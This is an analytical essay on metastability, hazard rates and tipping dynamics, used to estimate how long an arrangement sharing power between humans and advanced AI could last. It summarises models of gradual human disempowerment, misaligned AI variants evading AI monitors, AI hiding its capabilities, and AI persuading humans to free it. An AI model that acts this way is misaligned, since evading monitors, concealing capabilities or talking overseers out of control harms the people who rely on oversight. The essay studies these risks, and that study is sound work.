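# Metastability and how long unstable human–AI arrangements could last

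## Equilibrium, metastability and long transients

A mixed order is an arrangement in which humans and AI systems far more capable than humans both hold real power over outcomes. For instance, humans might keep the courts, the vote and most of the land, while AI systems run the factories and laboratories and control much of their output. Many writers argue that such an order could not be permanent, because the humans' share of power would depend on AI systems needing or caring about them, and neither is guaranteed to last.

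How long an unstable arrangement could last is a separate question from whether it will end. A pencil standing on its point and a medieval cathedral will both fall eventually, but the pencil will fall within seconds and the cathedral perhaps after another thousand years. Physicists, ecologists and game theorists have studied states that must end but can persist, and some of their findings about how long these states last apply well outside their fields. Their vocabulary is also useful because "unstable" covers several quite different situations.

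### Equilibrium in dynamics and in games

An equilibrium is a state that does not change by itself. If a single number x describes a system and changes at the rate dx/dt = f(x), an equilibrium, or fixed point, is any x where f(x) = 0. Koch and Nandan (2026), in *Generalized Saddle-Node Ghosts and Their Composite Structures in Dynamical Systems*, use the rule dx/dt = μ + x², where μ stands for the outside conditions. When μ = −1, the rate is zero at x = −1 and x = 1. The equilibrium at −1 is stable because x moves back towards it from either side. The rate is −0.19 at x = −0.9 and +0.21 at x = −1.1. The equilibrium at 1 is unstable. A system placed exactly there stays if nothing disturbs it, but x grows towards infinity if it starts slightly above 1 and falls towards −1 if it starts slightly below.

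The usual test of stability is thus what follows a small disturbance. LibreTexts' *Notions of Stability* classifies equilibria by whether the state returns to the equilibrium, stays close to it or diverges. The size of the disturbance matters. In the example, a push from −1 to 0.9 dies away, but a push from −1 to 1.1 does not. The gap between −1 and 1 is the barrier, the size of the shock needed to tip the system.

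In games, where the parties choose their behaviour, the standard notion of equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no party gains by changing its own behaviour alone. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, consider rules for how players adjust their behaviour over time. They require only that every Nash equilibrium be a fixed point, so that players who start there stay there. They prove that in some games no deterministic rule of this kind brings the players to a Nash equilibrium from every starting point. Knowing a game's equilibria is therefore not enough to know what its players will end up doing.

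Not all Nash equilibria are stable, either. Suppose the members of a population meet in pairs, each using either an old technical standard or a new one. Two users of the old standard gain 1 each, two users of the new one gain 2 each, and a mismatched pair gains nothing. If everyone uses the old standard, anyone who switches alone goes from 1 to 0, so nobody switches. This is a Nash equilibrium even though everyone would do better on the new standard. A population with two-thirds on the old standard and one-third on the new is also in equilibrium, because both choices then yield two-thirds on average. But if people gradually move towards whichever standard currently yields more, the slightest change in numbers sends the mixed population towards one standard or the other. A population that starts entirely on the old standard returns to it as long as less than a third of its members switch.

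### A ball on four kinds of ground

*Transient phenomena in ecology*, by the ecologist Alan Hastings, Abbott and colleagues, describes a system as a ball rolling on an uneven surface, where wells are stable equilibria and peaks are unstable ones. The ball's position determines what can cause it to move away.

The ball is fully stable when it sits in a valley too deep for any shock to lift it out, because it always rolls back to the bottom.

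A ball in a shallow hollow partway down a hillside also comes back if the knock is small. A harder knock sends it over the rim and down to the valley. The ball's position in the hollow is metastable, meaning that it recovers from small shocks but a large enough one will eventually end it. The height of the rim is called the barrier, and the size and frequency of the random knocks are called the noise. The expected time before the ball escapes depends very steeply on both.

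A ball on the crest of a ridge is in an unstable equilibrium, where any small departure grows. Few real systems start on a crest, but a system can come near one on its way elsewhere. A mountain pass slopes down on two sides and up on the other two. A ball that rolls down the ridge line into the pass will slow almost to a halt before it drops away to one side. Hastings and colleagues call this slow passage a crawl-by.

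The ball on a nearly flat slope has no resting point. It is always moving, but too slowly for anyone to notice. Koch and Nandan's rule produces this case when μ is just above zero. At μ = 0.01 the rate is never zero, but at x = 0 it is only 0.01, about a hundredth of its value at x = 1, so a system that starts well below zero spends most of its time moving slowly past x = 0. The two equilibria that existed at μ = −1 have met and vanished, leaving a plateau that specialists call a ghost. The system can leave the plateau without a shock because there is no barrier to cross.

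The literature does not always distinguish a state held in place by a barrier (the hollow) from a slow transient (the slope). Koch and Nandan use "metastable" for long transients in general, including slow slopes. Physicists usually reserve the word for a state with a barrier around it. This narrower sense is more useful for asking about lifetimes, because a barrier protects only against shocks, while a slow transient ends without one.

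Diamond is metastable at room temperature and ordinary pressure. Graphite is the stable form of carbon under those conditions and has lower energy, but a diamond's atoms would first have to break out of a very rigid arrangement to become graphite. The energy this takes is a high barrier, so the conversion takes millions to billions of years. Most natural diamonds are more than a billion years old, but they have been metastable only since volcanic eruptions carried them up from deep in the Earth, where high pressure makes diamond the stable form, tens to hundreds of millions of years ago. Above about 4,500 kelvin, diamond turns into graphite rapidly because heat makes the atoms jostle harder, and this greater noise pushes them over the barrier. Supercooled water, which is still liquid below 0 °C, is also metastable, and a vibration can be enough to freeze it.

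Someone who calls an arrangement unstable may therefore mean that it lies in a hollow, on a ridge or on a slope. None of these determines how long the arrangement will last, because the hollow may be deep or shallow, the ball may pass near the crest or far from it, and the slope may be steep or gentle. All three can fairly be called "formally unstable" because the state is not permanent in the model, however long it lasts.

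Recent models of humans and AI examine stability without giving durations in years. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, asks whether a relationship stays good for both sides as AI capability rises, but does not measure that rise in years. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) distinguishes long-run growth of both populations from the "eventual decline" of the human one, but gives no date for the decline. The model in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) is stable in simulations, where a society with moderate governance recovers from shocks to trust, physical systems and governance itself within 4.0 to 7.4 of the model's time units.

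This result need not conflict with Mohseni's, because one concerns what happens as conditions change and the other concerns recovery from particular shocks under given conditions. A ball in a shallow hollow would roll back after a small push, but could still roll away if the hollow changed shape. Quick recovery also doesn't show that a state is good. Without governance, the simulated society also recovered quickly, but to a state with little coexistence and much conflict.

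### The observer's horizon

Much theory concerns what a system does in the infinitely long run, when it spends almost none of its time in metastable states. Avrachenkov and Borkar (2018), in *Metastability in Stochastic Replicator Dynamics*, study games in which small random disturbances act on the players' behaviour. If the disturbances are tiny, the population spends practically all its time, over an infinite run, at only some of the stable equilibria. In the example of the two standards, the old one would not be among them, since a third of the population can overturn it while overturning the new one takes two-thirds. Avrachenkov and Borkar nonetheless think the excluded equilibria are important, because the population may stay near one for a long time "on time scales relevant to us". The old standard, for example, could last longer than the lives of the people who use it.

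Ecologists have come to a similar view from field data. They call a passing phase a long transient when it lasts so long that observers can mistake it for a permanent state. Hastings and colleagues require that the phase persist for a long time before it gives way to something else, and that the transition be much shorter than the phase. In a set of lecture slides, Hastings (2019) describes a long transient more loosely as one that lasts "longer than you'd think", roughly dozens of generations or more. *Nonequilibrium Transient Centers in Continuous-Time Systems* (2026) treats the eventual exit as essential, so a system that stays slow forever does not count as a long transient.

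How long a transient is depends on the system's own pace, so a phase that lasts many generations for its members can be brief for an outside observer, or the reverse. Among the cases that Hastings and colleagues collect, plankton communities went through 40 to 100 generations of transient behaviour in three to eight weeks. Off Canada's east coast, the shift from a sea dominated by small forage fish to one dominated by large bottom-dwelling fish took 20 years, or only five to eight generations of the large fish.

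A long transient can be very hard to recognise from inside. In *Nullclines, Subnullclines and the Asymptotic and Transient Attractors in Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics* (2026), some simulated populations slow down as if they were settling at a stable equilibrium, then decline rapidly. In *Management implications of long transients in ecological systems*, Francis, Abbott and colleagues describe real grassland plots in Minnesota where several years of added nitrogen let European grasses displace a varied native community. After the nitrogen stopped, the soil returned to its original low level, but the European grasses stayed dominant for decades. Those decades of observation fit two explanations. The plots may have reached a different stable state, in which case the natives will not return without help, or they may be moving slowly past an unstable equilibrium, in which case the natives will slowly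 return unaided.

Mistaking a long transient for a stable equilibrium can lead to a poor choice of remedy. Francis and colleagues also simulated an invading species that stays rare for a while before it takes over. An analyst who took the early calm for a stable equilibrium would have judged all the available remedies about equally good, including adding more of the native species, which in fact worked much worse than the others. A mixed order that had run smoothly for thirty years would pose a similar problem. Its record would be real evidence against a steep slope or a very shallow hollow, but weak evidence of permanence.

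### Hazard rate, survival and half-life

The hazard rate, which comes from engineering and insurance, is the most convenient measure for describing how long an arrangement lasts. It is the chance per year that the arrangement ends, given that it has lasted until then. IEEE's *Hazard Function* gives it as h(t) = f(t) / [1 − F(t)], where F(t) is the probability that the arrangement has ended by time t and f(t) is the rate at which F(t) grows. The probability that the arrangement survives to time t is S(t) = exp(−H(t)), where H(t) is the hazard rate added up from the start until t.

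If the hazard h is constant, the probability of surviving to time t is e^(−ht), the mean lifetime is 1/h, and the half-life, after which half of a set of similar arrangements have ended, is about 0.69/h. A hazard of 1% a year gives a mean lifetime of 100 years, a half-life of 69 years and a 37% chance of lasting a century. The mean is longer than the half-life because a few very long survivors raise it; about one arrangement in twenty would last at least 300 years.

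| Constant hazard per year | Half-life | Mean lifetime | Chance of lasting 30 years | Chance of lasting 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 years | 10 years | 5% | under 0.01% |
| 1% | 69 years | 100 years | 74% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 1,000 years | 97% | 90% |

Every row of the table describes an arrangement that is certain to end. An arrangement has a 61% chance of lasting fifty years at an annual hazard of 1% and a 95% chance at 0.1%, so fifty calm years are only weak evidence that the hazard is the lower one.

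Under a constant hazard, an arrangement's age doesn't affect how much longer it is likely to last. At 1% a year, one that has stood for sixty years still has an expected remaining life of a hundred years. This is a reasonable description of a ball in a hollow, as long as the height of the rim and the strength of the knocks don't change, because a ball that has survived a thousand knocks is no nearer the rim than before. It doesn't fit a ball on a slope that takes a hundred years to cross. That ball also has a mean lifetime of a century, but its chance of lasting fifty years is close to 100%, instead of 61%, and after ninety-nine years it has one year left.

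The hazard can also change as underlying conditions change. Suppose it is 1% a year for twenty years and then, as AI systems come to depend less on humans, 10% a year for the next ten. The chance of lasting all thirty years would be 30%, compared with 74% if the hazard had stayed at 1%, yet the two cases would look the same for the first twenty years.

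## Why a mixed human–AI order is said to be bound to tip

In the essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, doubts that humans could command machines far more intelligent than themselves for long. His example is Star Trek, where starships have advanced computers that still take orders from a human crew. He calls this an "incredibly unstable equilibrium" and finds it hard to imagine as anything but a transition stage of about a decade, after which computers would run the ships entirely and the ships would no longer need large hallways or artificial gravity.

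Buterin argues that a human in command would be less intelligent than the machine and have less information, so civilisations in which humans let machines take charge would outperform those in which humans insist on control. The machines might also persuade humans to free them. Buterin asks readers to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old, and suspects that most could talk the child into signing a paper setting them free.

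Competition would wear down human control gradually, at a rate that depends on how much it handicaps those who keep it and how hard their rivals press. Persuasion could upset it suddenly, in any year. Neither argument yields a figure of ten years. Buterin gives that figure without deriving it, in a passing remark about fictional starships, and it is best read as an intuition that the time is short. Buterin also doesn't think a bad outcome is certain. The follow-up essay *d/acc* (2025) warns of "irreversible human disempowerment" if people build the technology in the wrong ways.

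### Institutions that needed people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could lose power without any machine seizing it. They start by observing that economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well. People bring some of this about deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think much of it happens because these institutions cannot run without human labour and thought.

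People have money to spend mainly because their work is useful. Labour has received around 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of that output. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has given rulers a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services. Ideologies have needed living followers, so the most destructive ones tended to disappear along with the communities that held them.

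AI that does the same work better or more cheaply would remove these reasons one by one. A government that lives on taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. A company that keeps humans in charge of every decision loses business to one that doesn't. The changes also reinforce each other, because companies that gain from replacing workers can use the proceeds to influence laws and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. Kulveit and colleagues expect the resulting loss of influence to be effectively irreversible.

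Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people stay wealthy, and perhaps grow wealthier, while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero. In the absolute case, AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until they struggle to meet basic needs. Even in the relative case, a mixed order would already be over, because humans would no longer hold real power. People might not notice this loss. In a simplified trajectory that Kulveit and colleagues plot, wages grow while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before automation is complete.

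The strength of this argument depends on how much the present arrangement rests on the need for humans. Kulveit and colleagues say that the contribution of this need is hard to recognise because nobody has ever seen a society without it, which also makes it hard to measure. If law, habit and sympathy matter more than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, a mixed order could outlast the need for humans by some time. The argument therefore implies which way a mixed order will change, but not how quickly.

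### When a deal can be good for both sides

Mohseni models this dependence as a bargaining problem. Humans and AI divide one unit of resources, with humans getting a share x and the AI the rest. The AI's capability, κ (kappa), is its output per unit of resources. The AI reaches full productivity only if humans receive at least x̄ (x-bar), the share needed to sustain the human labour, institutions and infrastructure it uses. Otherwise its productivity falls to a fraction θ (theta) of the full level. This fraction measures the AI's independence, from 0 if it produces nothing without humans to 1 if it loses nothing without them.

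Mohseni models human welfare as 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the share of resources humans receive and s is how productive AI has made those resources for them. Before AI, humans had all the resources (x = 1) and s was 1. To be equally well off afterwards, they need sx = 1, which means a share of x_h = 1/s. If AI makes each unit of resources ten times as productive for humans (s = 10), they need a tenth of the resources.

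Suppose the AI does not care about humans at all. Working alone it would produce κθ. If it gives humans a share x of at least x̄, it produces κ(1 − x), so it comes out ahead only if x is less than 1 − θ. Humans come out ahead only if x is more than x_h. A deal that is good for both therefore exists only while

θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h).

With κ = 100, s = 10 and x̄ = 0.05, an AI at θ = 0.7 would produce 70 on its own. If it gives humans 20% of the resources, it produces 80, and humans get twice what they need to match their old welfare. At θ = 0.95 it would produce 95 on its own, so it would give up at most 5% of the resources, but humans need 10%. Raising κ to 1,000 multiplies all the output figures by ten and leaves the conclusions unchanged. Greater capability ends the exchange only if it comes with greater independence.

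Humans may not get a good deal even when one exists. An AI with strong bargaining power, perhaps because it is more patient or acts faster, can leave them with only what they would have if talks failed, or just enough to keep them working if that is more. Either can be less than they had before AI. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of the model's parameters. A deal good for both sides existed in 62% of them, but without any alignment, bargaining produced one in only 37%. These percentages reflect the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities. On Mohseni's illustrative path, where s = 3, bargaining starts to leave humans worse off than before AI when θ is about 0.34, although a better deal remains possible until θ reaches 0.67.

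Humans may also have leverage because they can do damage. Mohseni writes γ (gamma) for the output the AI would lose in a conflict, as a fraction of the most it could produce. The AI will then give up shares approaching 1 − θ + γ instead of 1 − θ. Once it is fully independent, humans keep their old welfare only if γ is larger than x_h. At s = 10, they would have to be able to destroy more than a tenth of what the AI could produce. Because γ is a fraction, it shrinks as the AI's output grows. Damage equal to 15% of output today equals 1.5% when output is ten times larger. Mohseni doesn't count an arrangement that rests only on threats as mutualism, since the AI would be better off without humans. It could still be a mixed order, because the ability to threaten is a form of power.

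The model also implies that a mixed order could end for most people long before it ended for the few who control what the AI needs. If several identical groups can supply those inputs, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. Mohseni considers a case in which 5% of the population controls the essential inputs, such as computing. This elite stays above its old welfare without any alignment until θ reaches 0.92. The rest of the population already needs a highly aligned AI to do so at θ = 0.5, assuming it has less bargaining power and more to lose in a conflict.

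### Alignment once leverage is gone

If the AI is fully independent and humans cannot hurt it, they keep only what it chooses to leave them. Mohseni measures alignment by α (alpha), the weight between 0 and 1 that the AI gives to human welfare as against its own goal. For humans to do better than before AI, α must be greater than

κx_h / (κx_h + b),

where b is pre-AI welfare, about 0.63. The term κx_h is the output the AI gives up by leaving humans the share they need, so a more capable AI gives up more. At s = 10, the required alignment is at least 0.61 for κ = 10, 0.94 for κ = 100 and 0.994 for κ = 1,000. The exact figures depend on the units for welfare and output, so only the trend means much. It approaches perfect alignment if extra resources become ever more valuable to the AI relative to their value to humans.

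An AI's care for humans has less effect on the bargain if it is directed at a measurable proxy that only partly tracks their welfare. Suppose the proxy reflects only half of any real change in welfare. An alignment of 0.9 towards the proxy then has the same effect on the bargain as an alignment of 0.82 towards welfare itself.

An order in which humans live well on the AI's generosity is not a mixed order, because they hold no power in it. Mohseni has a further result that comes closer to the question of power. It concerns humans who value being able to correct the AI so much that no gain in consumption would make up for losing that ability, and an AI with a bounded goal and overwhelming bargaining power. Humans then stay above their old welfare only if

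α ≥ ρg / (ρg + c),

where c is the weight humans put on control, ρ (rho) is how likely they are to use it to correct the AI, and g, at most 1, is how fully the AI achieves its goal under the deal. With c = 0.5 and g = 1, the AI needs an alignment of 0.5 if ρ = 0.5 and 0.67 if ρ = 1. It takes more care to accept oversight that works well. But capability does not appear in the formula, so a mixed order that rests on the AI's willingness to accept correction need not expire as AI grows more capable.

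### A tipping point among AI systems

Alignment may not last, because there will be many AI systems and people will copy, modify and retire them. An AI that leaves resources to humans has less to grow with than one that keeps everything. Mohseni supposes that aligned variants leave humans a share x_a of their resources, misaligned ones leave nothing, and each variant grows in proportion to what it keeps. In this model, monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources. Misaligned variants spread whenever the expected penalty, σq, is smaller than x_a.

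The monitors may themselves be AI systems from the same population. Detection then gets worse as misaligned variants spread, and Mohseni sets q = q₀(1 − z), where z is the misaligned share and q₀ is the detection rate when there are none. If σq₀ is larger than x_a, there is a tipping point at

z† = 1 − x_a/(σq₀).

Misaligned variants die out if their share of the population is below the tipping point and take over if it is above. Suppose aligned systems leave humans 10% of resources and a detected offender loses half of what it has. With a detection rate of 80%, the tipping point is 75%, so the population can recover even if most systems are misaligned. The tipping point falls to 50% with 40% detection and to 20% with 25% detection. At 20% detection it reaches zero, and a single misaligned variant can spread. Leaving more to humans also lowers the tipping point. If aligned systems left them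 30% instead of 10%, it would fall from 75% to 25% at 80% detection.

An aligned population of this kind is metastable, with z† as its barrier. An isolated fault would die out, but a flawed update copied to most systems at once might push the population over it. Mohseni also expects the barrier to shrink over time, partly because capable systems may have reasons to hide what they can do.

AI systems that all care about humans to some degree can still fail to support them. Each AI that cares benefits when another spends resources on human welfare, so each would rather leave that spending to others. An AI that cares too little keeps more of its resources, grows faster and comes to hold most of the total. Mohseni proves that one such AI is enough to reduce the human share to x_h or below in finite time.

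### Conditions without dates

Mohseni's illustrative path runs from 0, for a dependent AI, to 1, for a fully independent one, and its values don't correspond to dates. Average human welfare on that path falls below its pre-AI level at 0.75 with a fixed population of AI variants whose alignment differs, and at 0.68, 0.49 or 0.29 when selection among the variants is slow, medium or fast. If nobody sanctions misaligned variants and aligned systems leave humans 10% of resources, the misaligned variants' share grows from 1% to half in about 46 of the model's time units, but a unit could be a year or an hour.

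The model gives a lifetime only if we assume how fast the AI's independence rises. Suppose its dependence on humans, 1 − θ, starts at 1 and halves every ten years. Then, as long as x̄ is smaller than x_h, exchange can work while 2^(−t/10) is greater than 1/s. This holds until t = 10 × log₂(s), which is about 33 years at s = 10 and 66 years at s = 100.

| Time for dependence to halve | Exchange can work for, at s = 10 | At s = 100 |
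|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 7 years | 13 years |
| 10 years | 33 years | 66 years |
| 30 years | 100 years | 199 years |

The halving time matters much more than s. Doubling the halving time doubles the lifetime, while making resources ten times as productive for humans adds only about 3.3 halvings. Buterin's decade would correspond to a halving time of three years at s = 10, though nothing in the essay supports that rate.

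These lifetimes are upper limits because the AI's bargaining power can leave humans worse off earlier. The share needed to sustain human labour, x̄, can also shorten them. If x̄ stays at 5%, exchange at s = 100 can work for only 43 years, because by then the AI gains less from human cooperation than it gives up to keep humans working.

Exchange can last longer if s keeps growing. If s started at 10 and doubled every twenty years, exchange would work for 66 years instead of 33. If s doubles every ten years or faster, and x̄ halves at least as fast, exchange could continue indefinitely. Humans would contribute less and less to the AI's output, but the share they needed would shrink just as quickly. This works only if the AI's dependence on humans never reaches zero. If the AI became fully independent in year 50, exchange would end then, however productive human resources had become.

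### How firm the premises are

Mohseni assumes, without deriving it, that AI becomes more independent of humans as it becomes more capable. Its dependence would end if it could do all the work humans do, or if robots could build and supply computing without human help. But new tasks for humans might keep appearing, as they have after earlier waves of automation, and Mohseni accepts that the dependence might then never end.

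Some economists make the stronger claim that humans will stay employed through comparative advantage even if AI is better at everything, because the supply of AI is limited. Mohseni replies that humans could be useful to AI and still receive too little. If human cooperation adds 3% to the AI's output and humans need 10% of resources to live as well as before, an AI that doesn't care about them will not give them that much. Competition between AI systems for human partners would not get humans the 10% either, since no system would offer more than the 3% it gains.

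The claim that alignment must become nearly perfect depends on the AI's goals being insatiable. In Mohseni's parameter tests, humans needed an alignment of 0.9 or more in about 42% of cases when the value of the AI's output grew with its capability, and in none when it didn't. Economic growth could also lower the alignment needed. If s = κ as both rise, an alignment of about 0.73 is enough however capable the AI becomes. Mohseni answers that technology can reduce the land, food and energy people need only up to a point, while an open-ended goal can use any amount. That is a fair point about open-ended goals, but it doesn't show that future AI systems will have them.

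An AI that can get what it wants without taking anything from humans might leave them alone. Mohseni agrees that humans would then lose nothing, and treats this outcome as the end of mutualism but not as a harm. People might go on running their own affairs under such an arrangement, but only as long as the AI did not want the resources they hold.

Laws and institutions are perhaps the most natural way to hold a mixed order together, and some proposals would extend contract and property rights to AI systems for this purpose. Mohseni objects that laws can bind an AI after humans have lost their leverage only if something enforces them. The enforcer would have to be another AI, in which case it matters whether that AI cares about humans, or a constraint built into the AI itself, which is a form of alignment. If AI instead stays a tool, the same problem arises with the people who control it.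 This is a good argument against relying on law forever, but a weaker guide to how long a law can last once nobody powerful needs it.

The model also omits delay. Mohseni compares the bargain the parties would strike at each point along the path, as if they renegotiated continuously. Real arrangements tend to change in steps, when a contract expires or a crisis forces a new settlement, so a mixed order might last for years after the condition for exchange fails. It might also end sooner, since Mohseni shows that humans who expect worse terms later may halt AI development while they still can.

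### The workshops on life after AGI

Several of these questions came up at a series of workshops on what stable arrangements might follow artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what humans can. David Duvenaud, Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, organised the first workshop in July 2025.

The researcher Joe Carlsmith asked whether anyone with good values could compete with "locusts", agents that use all their resources to replicate as fast as possible. Schaeffer (2025), in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, records that Carlsmith distinguished the disadvantages that come from developing and deploying aligned AI from those that come from the values themselves, such as having to refuse to do certain things. Better engineering could reduce the first kind. But an agent that refuses to do certain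 things will always have fewer options than one that doesn't, so the second kind could last as long as the competition does.

Two other talks disagreed directly. Morgan MacInnes, presenting work with Allan Dafoe, argued that competition sometimes pushes states to treat their own citizens badly. Liam Patell replied with a model from evolutionary game theory. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, citizens' welfare can survive in equilibrium under certain conditions, for example when only two states compete. However, a world with only two competitors is a very special case.

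Duvenaud concluded in *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path on which human interests are respected after AGI. Duvenaud also wrote that "it's not obvious we're doomed" and described the best available plan as "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". The lack of a proposal is weak evidence that no stable outcome exists, especially since few people had worked on the question. Duvenaud wished that the organisers had pressed speakers for more precise hypotheses, and neither summary of the workshop contains an estimate of how long any arrangement would last.

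One organiser said that a second workshop, in San Diego in December 2025, also produced no good answers, but that participants were beginning to agree on some useful ways to approach the problem. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, which announced a third workshop for May 2026 in Berkeley, still listed as an open question whether any equilibria "preserve non-competitive human values". The programme included a talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on "A typical, reasonably-good future". There seems to be no published summary of the meeting's conclusions.

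## Lifetimes set by shocks

A mixed order could also end while the conditions that support it stay the same, if a large shock or an unlucky run of small ones pushed it over the barrier. The bargaining models don't include waiting times, but physicists and game theorists have derived formulas for how long such an escape takes on average.

### How noise carries a system over a barrier

Suppose that small random pushes now act all the time on x in the earlier rule, dx/dt = −1 + x², which has a stable equilibrium at −1 and an unstable one at 1. After a push away from −1, x usually drifts back. Sometimes several pushes in the same direction come close together, and x climbs partway towards 1 before falling back. The system escapes only when a run of pushes takes x past 1, after which x keeps increasing even without further pushes.

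Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, reviews how mathematicians turned this picture into a proof. They divide time into stretches long enough for the system to settle back near the bottom, and treat each stretch as a separate attempt to escape. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the system needs 1/p attempts on average. When the noise is weak, p shrinks exponentially as the barrier grows, which gives

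mean escape time ≈ C × e^(ΔV/ε).

Here V is the height of the landscape, whose downhill slope gives the system's drift (dx/dt = −dV/dx), ΔV is the height of the barrier, and ε is the strength of the noise. The chemists Jacobus van 't Hoff and Svante Arrhenius found the exponential part in the nineteenth century while studying reaction rates. Henry Eyring and Hendrik Kramers later worked out the prefactor C, which in one dimension is 2π divided by the square root of the product of the curvatures at the bottom of the hollow and the top of the barrier. A flatter bottom or top makes escape slower.

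For the rule above, V = x − x³/3, so the barrier is 4/3 high and C is π. If ε is 0.27, the ratio of barrier to noise is about 5 and the mean escape time is about 470 time units. Halving the noise raises the ratio to about 10 and the mean escape time to about 69,000. Raising the ratio from 5 to 10 multiplies the mean escape time by e⁵, or about 148, in any system. The table shows the effect if C is one month.

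| Barrier divided by noise | Mean lifetime if C is one month |
|---|---|
| 5 | 12 years |
| 8 | 250 years |
| 10 | 1,800 years |
| 15 | 270,000 years |

This steepness makes lifetimes very hard to predict. If we knew only that the ratio lay between 8 and 12, the lifetime could be anywhere from 250 to 14,000 years. An error in C matters much less, since doubling C only doubles the lifetime.

Each attempt to escape starts again from the bottom, so the chance of escape per unit of time is nearly constant. Berglund cites a 1983 proof that, as the noise becomes weak, the chance of surviving for s times the mean lifetime approaches e^(−s). The crossing takes a negligible part of the total time. A metastable order could therefore look much the same for centuries and then end within a few years.

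### Mistakes instead of knocks

In games, the noise comes from players who make mistakes or experiment. Many games have several equilibria, and Dean Foster and Peyton Young used this noise in 1990 to choose between them. Miękisz (2019) gives their definition in *Long-run behavior of games with many players*. A state is stochastically stable if the share of time a population spends in it over an infinite run does not shrink to zero as the noise does.

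Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, applied this idea to a finite population whose members usually move towards the more successful option but sometimes switch at random. In symmetric games with two options and two stable equilibria, they found that the population spends more time in the long run at the risk-dominant equilibrium, the one whose option does better against an opponent equally likely to choose either. Young reached the same result in a separate article that year.

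The two technical standards from earlier illustrate what this means for waiting times. A matched pair gains 1 each on the old standard and 2 each on the new. Suppose ten people all use the old standard. In each period, everyone picks the standard that would have paid better against the previous period's mix, but errs with probability ε. If three people try the new standard by mistake, they go back to the old one, but if four do, the new standard pays better and everyone else follows.

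If tipping required m particular people to err in the same period, the average wait would be 1/ε^m. At ε = 0.1, that is 100 periods for m = 2 and 10,000 for m = 4. In the group of ten, errors by any four people are enough, and there are 210 ways to choose them, so the average wait is about 78 periods at ε = 0.1 and about 500,000 at ε = 0.01. This is why game theorists say that the wait is "of order" ε^(−m). The exponent describes how quickly the wait grows as mistakes become rarer, but the length of the wait also depends on how many combinations of mistakes are enough to cause tipping.

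Going back from the new standard to the old one takes seven mistakes, so at ε = 0.1 the average wait is about 110,000 periods. Over an infinite run, the group therefore spends more than 99.9% of its time on the new standard. The old standard is unstable in this sense at ε = 0.01 too, even though a group that started with it would then keep it for half a million periods on average.

Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, argued that in large populations where anyone may meet anyone, tipping the population takes so many simultaneous mistakes that history largely determines what people do over any realistic period. *On the occupation measure of evolution models with vanishing mutations* (2026) gives a general upper bound: the expected time to reach the states favoured in the long run is at most of order ε^(−CR), where CR, the coradius, measures how many mistakes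 it takes to get there from the worst starting point.

Avrachenkov and Borkar connect games to Kramers's law more directly. They study populations that follow replicator dynamics, in which an option's share grows when its payoff is above average. They consider only games in which a single function, the potential, describes every player's incentives. A change of variables then makes the population move something like a ball rolling on a sphere under random knocks, so the mathematics of escape over a barrier applies. If the noise is small but not too small, the population stays near one equilibrium for a long time, then jumps abruptly to another, often enough for an observer to see several jumps.

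### Why tipping can be much faster

Ellison (2000), in *Basins of Attraction*, showed that populations change faster when they can pass through intermediate states that are stable on their own. Suppose four particular people must change, one after another, and each change lasts once made. At ε = 0.1, this takes four waits of ten periods, or 40 periods, compared with 10,000 if all four had to change at once. *Symbiosis emergence and abandonment in nature* (2025) models how species form partnerships. In that model, one steady state takes seven mutations to leave and another takes three, but there are also mixed states that a single mutation can upset.

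A mixed order would be vulnerable in the same way if humans gave up power through a series of small, lasting concessions. No concession would need a large shock, and the total time would be the sum of the waits between concessions rather than their product.

Tipping is also faster when people deal mainly with their neighbours. Suppose 1,000 people use the old standard, and each errs with probability 0.01 each period. If everyone deals with everyone, 334 must err in the same period, and the average wait is more than 10^390 periods. If they stand in a ring and each deals only with the two people beside them, two neighbours who err in the same period are enough. Each of the two then has one partner on each standard. Matching on the new standard pays 2 and matching on the old pays only 1, so both keep the new one. The people on either side of them face the same choice and switch too. Such a pair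 appears within about ten periods on average, and the whole ring changes within a few hundred. *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion* finds the same pattern throughout the research on networks, with innovations taking hold in small, close-knit groups and spreading from there.

*Spatial effect on stochastic dynamics of bistable evolutionary games* (So, Ohtsuki and Kato, 2014) compares the lifetimes of two stable states in a well-mixed population and in a ring of local groups. In a well-mixed population, the lifetime of either state grows exponentially with the number of people. In a ring, the lifetime of the weaker (risk-dominated) state stops growing once the ring passes a critical length. Beyond that length, a cluster of converts spreads by itself once it reaches a certain size, which does not depend on the size of the ring. The stronger state's lifetime keeps growing, because almost the whole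 ring would have to change at once to overturn it. In simulations with a critical length of about 71 groups, a ring of 35 groups tipped almost uniformly, while in a ring of 140 the change started in one region and spread. Faster movement of people between groups makes the population behave as if it were well mixed, which lengthens the weaker state's life.

How long a mixed order lasts therefore depends mainly on whether handing control to AI or keeping humans in power works better in a divided world. If firms and states that hand control to AI outperform the others even when only half the world has done so, having many independent countries would offer little protection, since the loss of one region could spread to the rest. If those that keep humans in power do better, human control would spread back into regions that had lost it.

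### A population of AI agents

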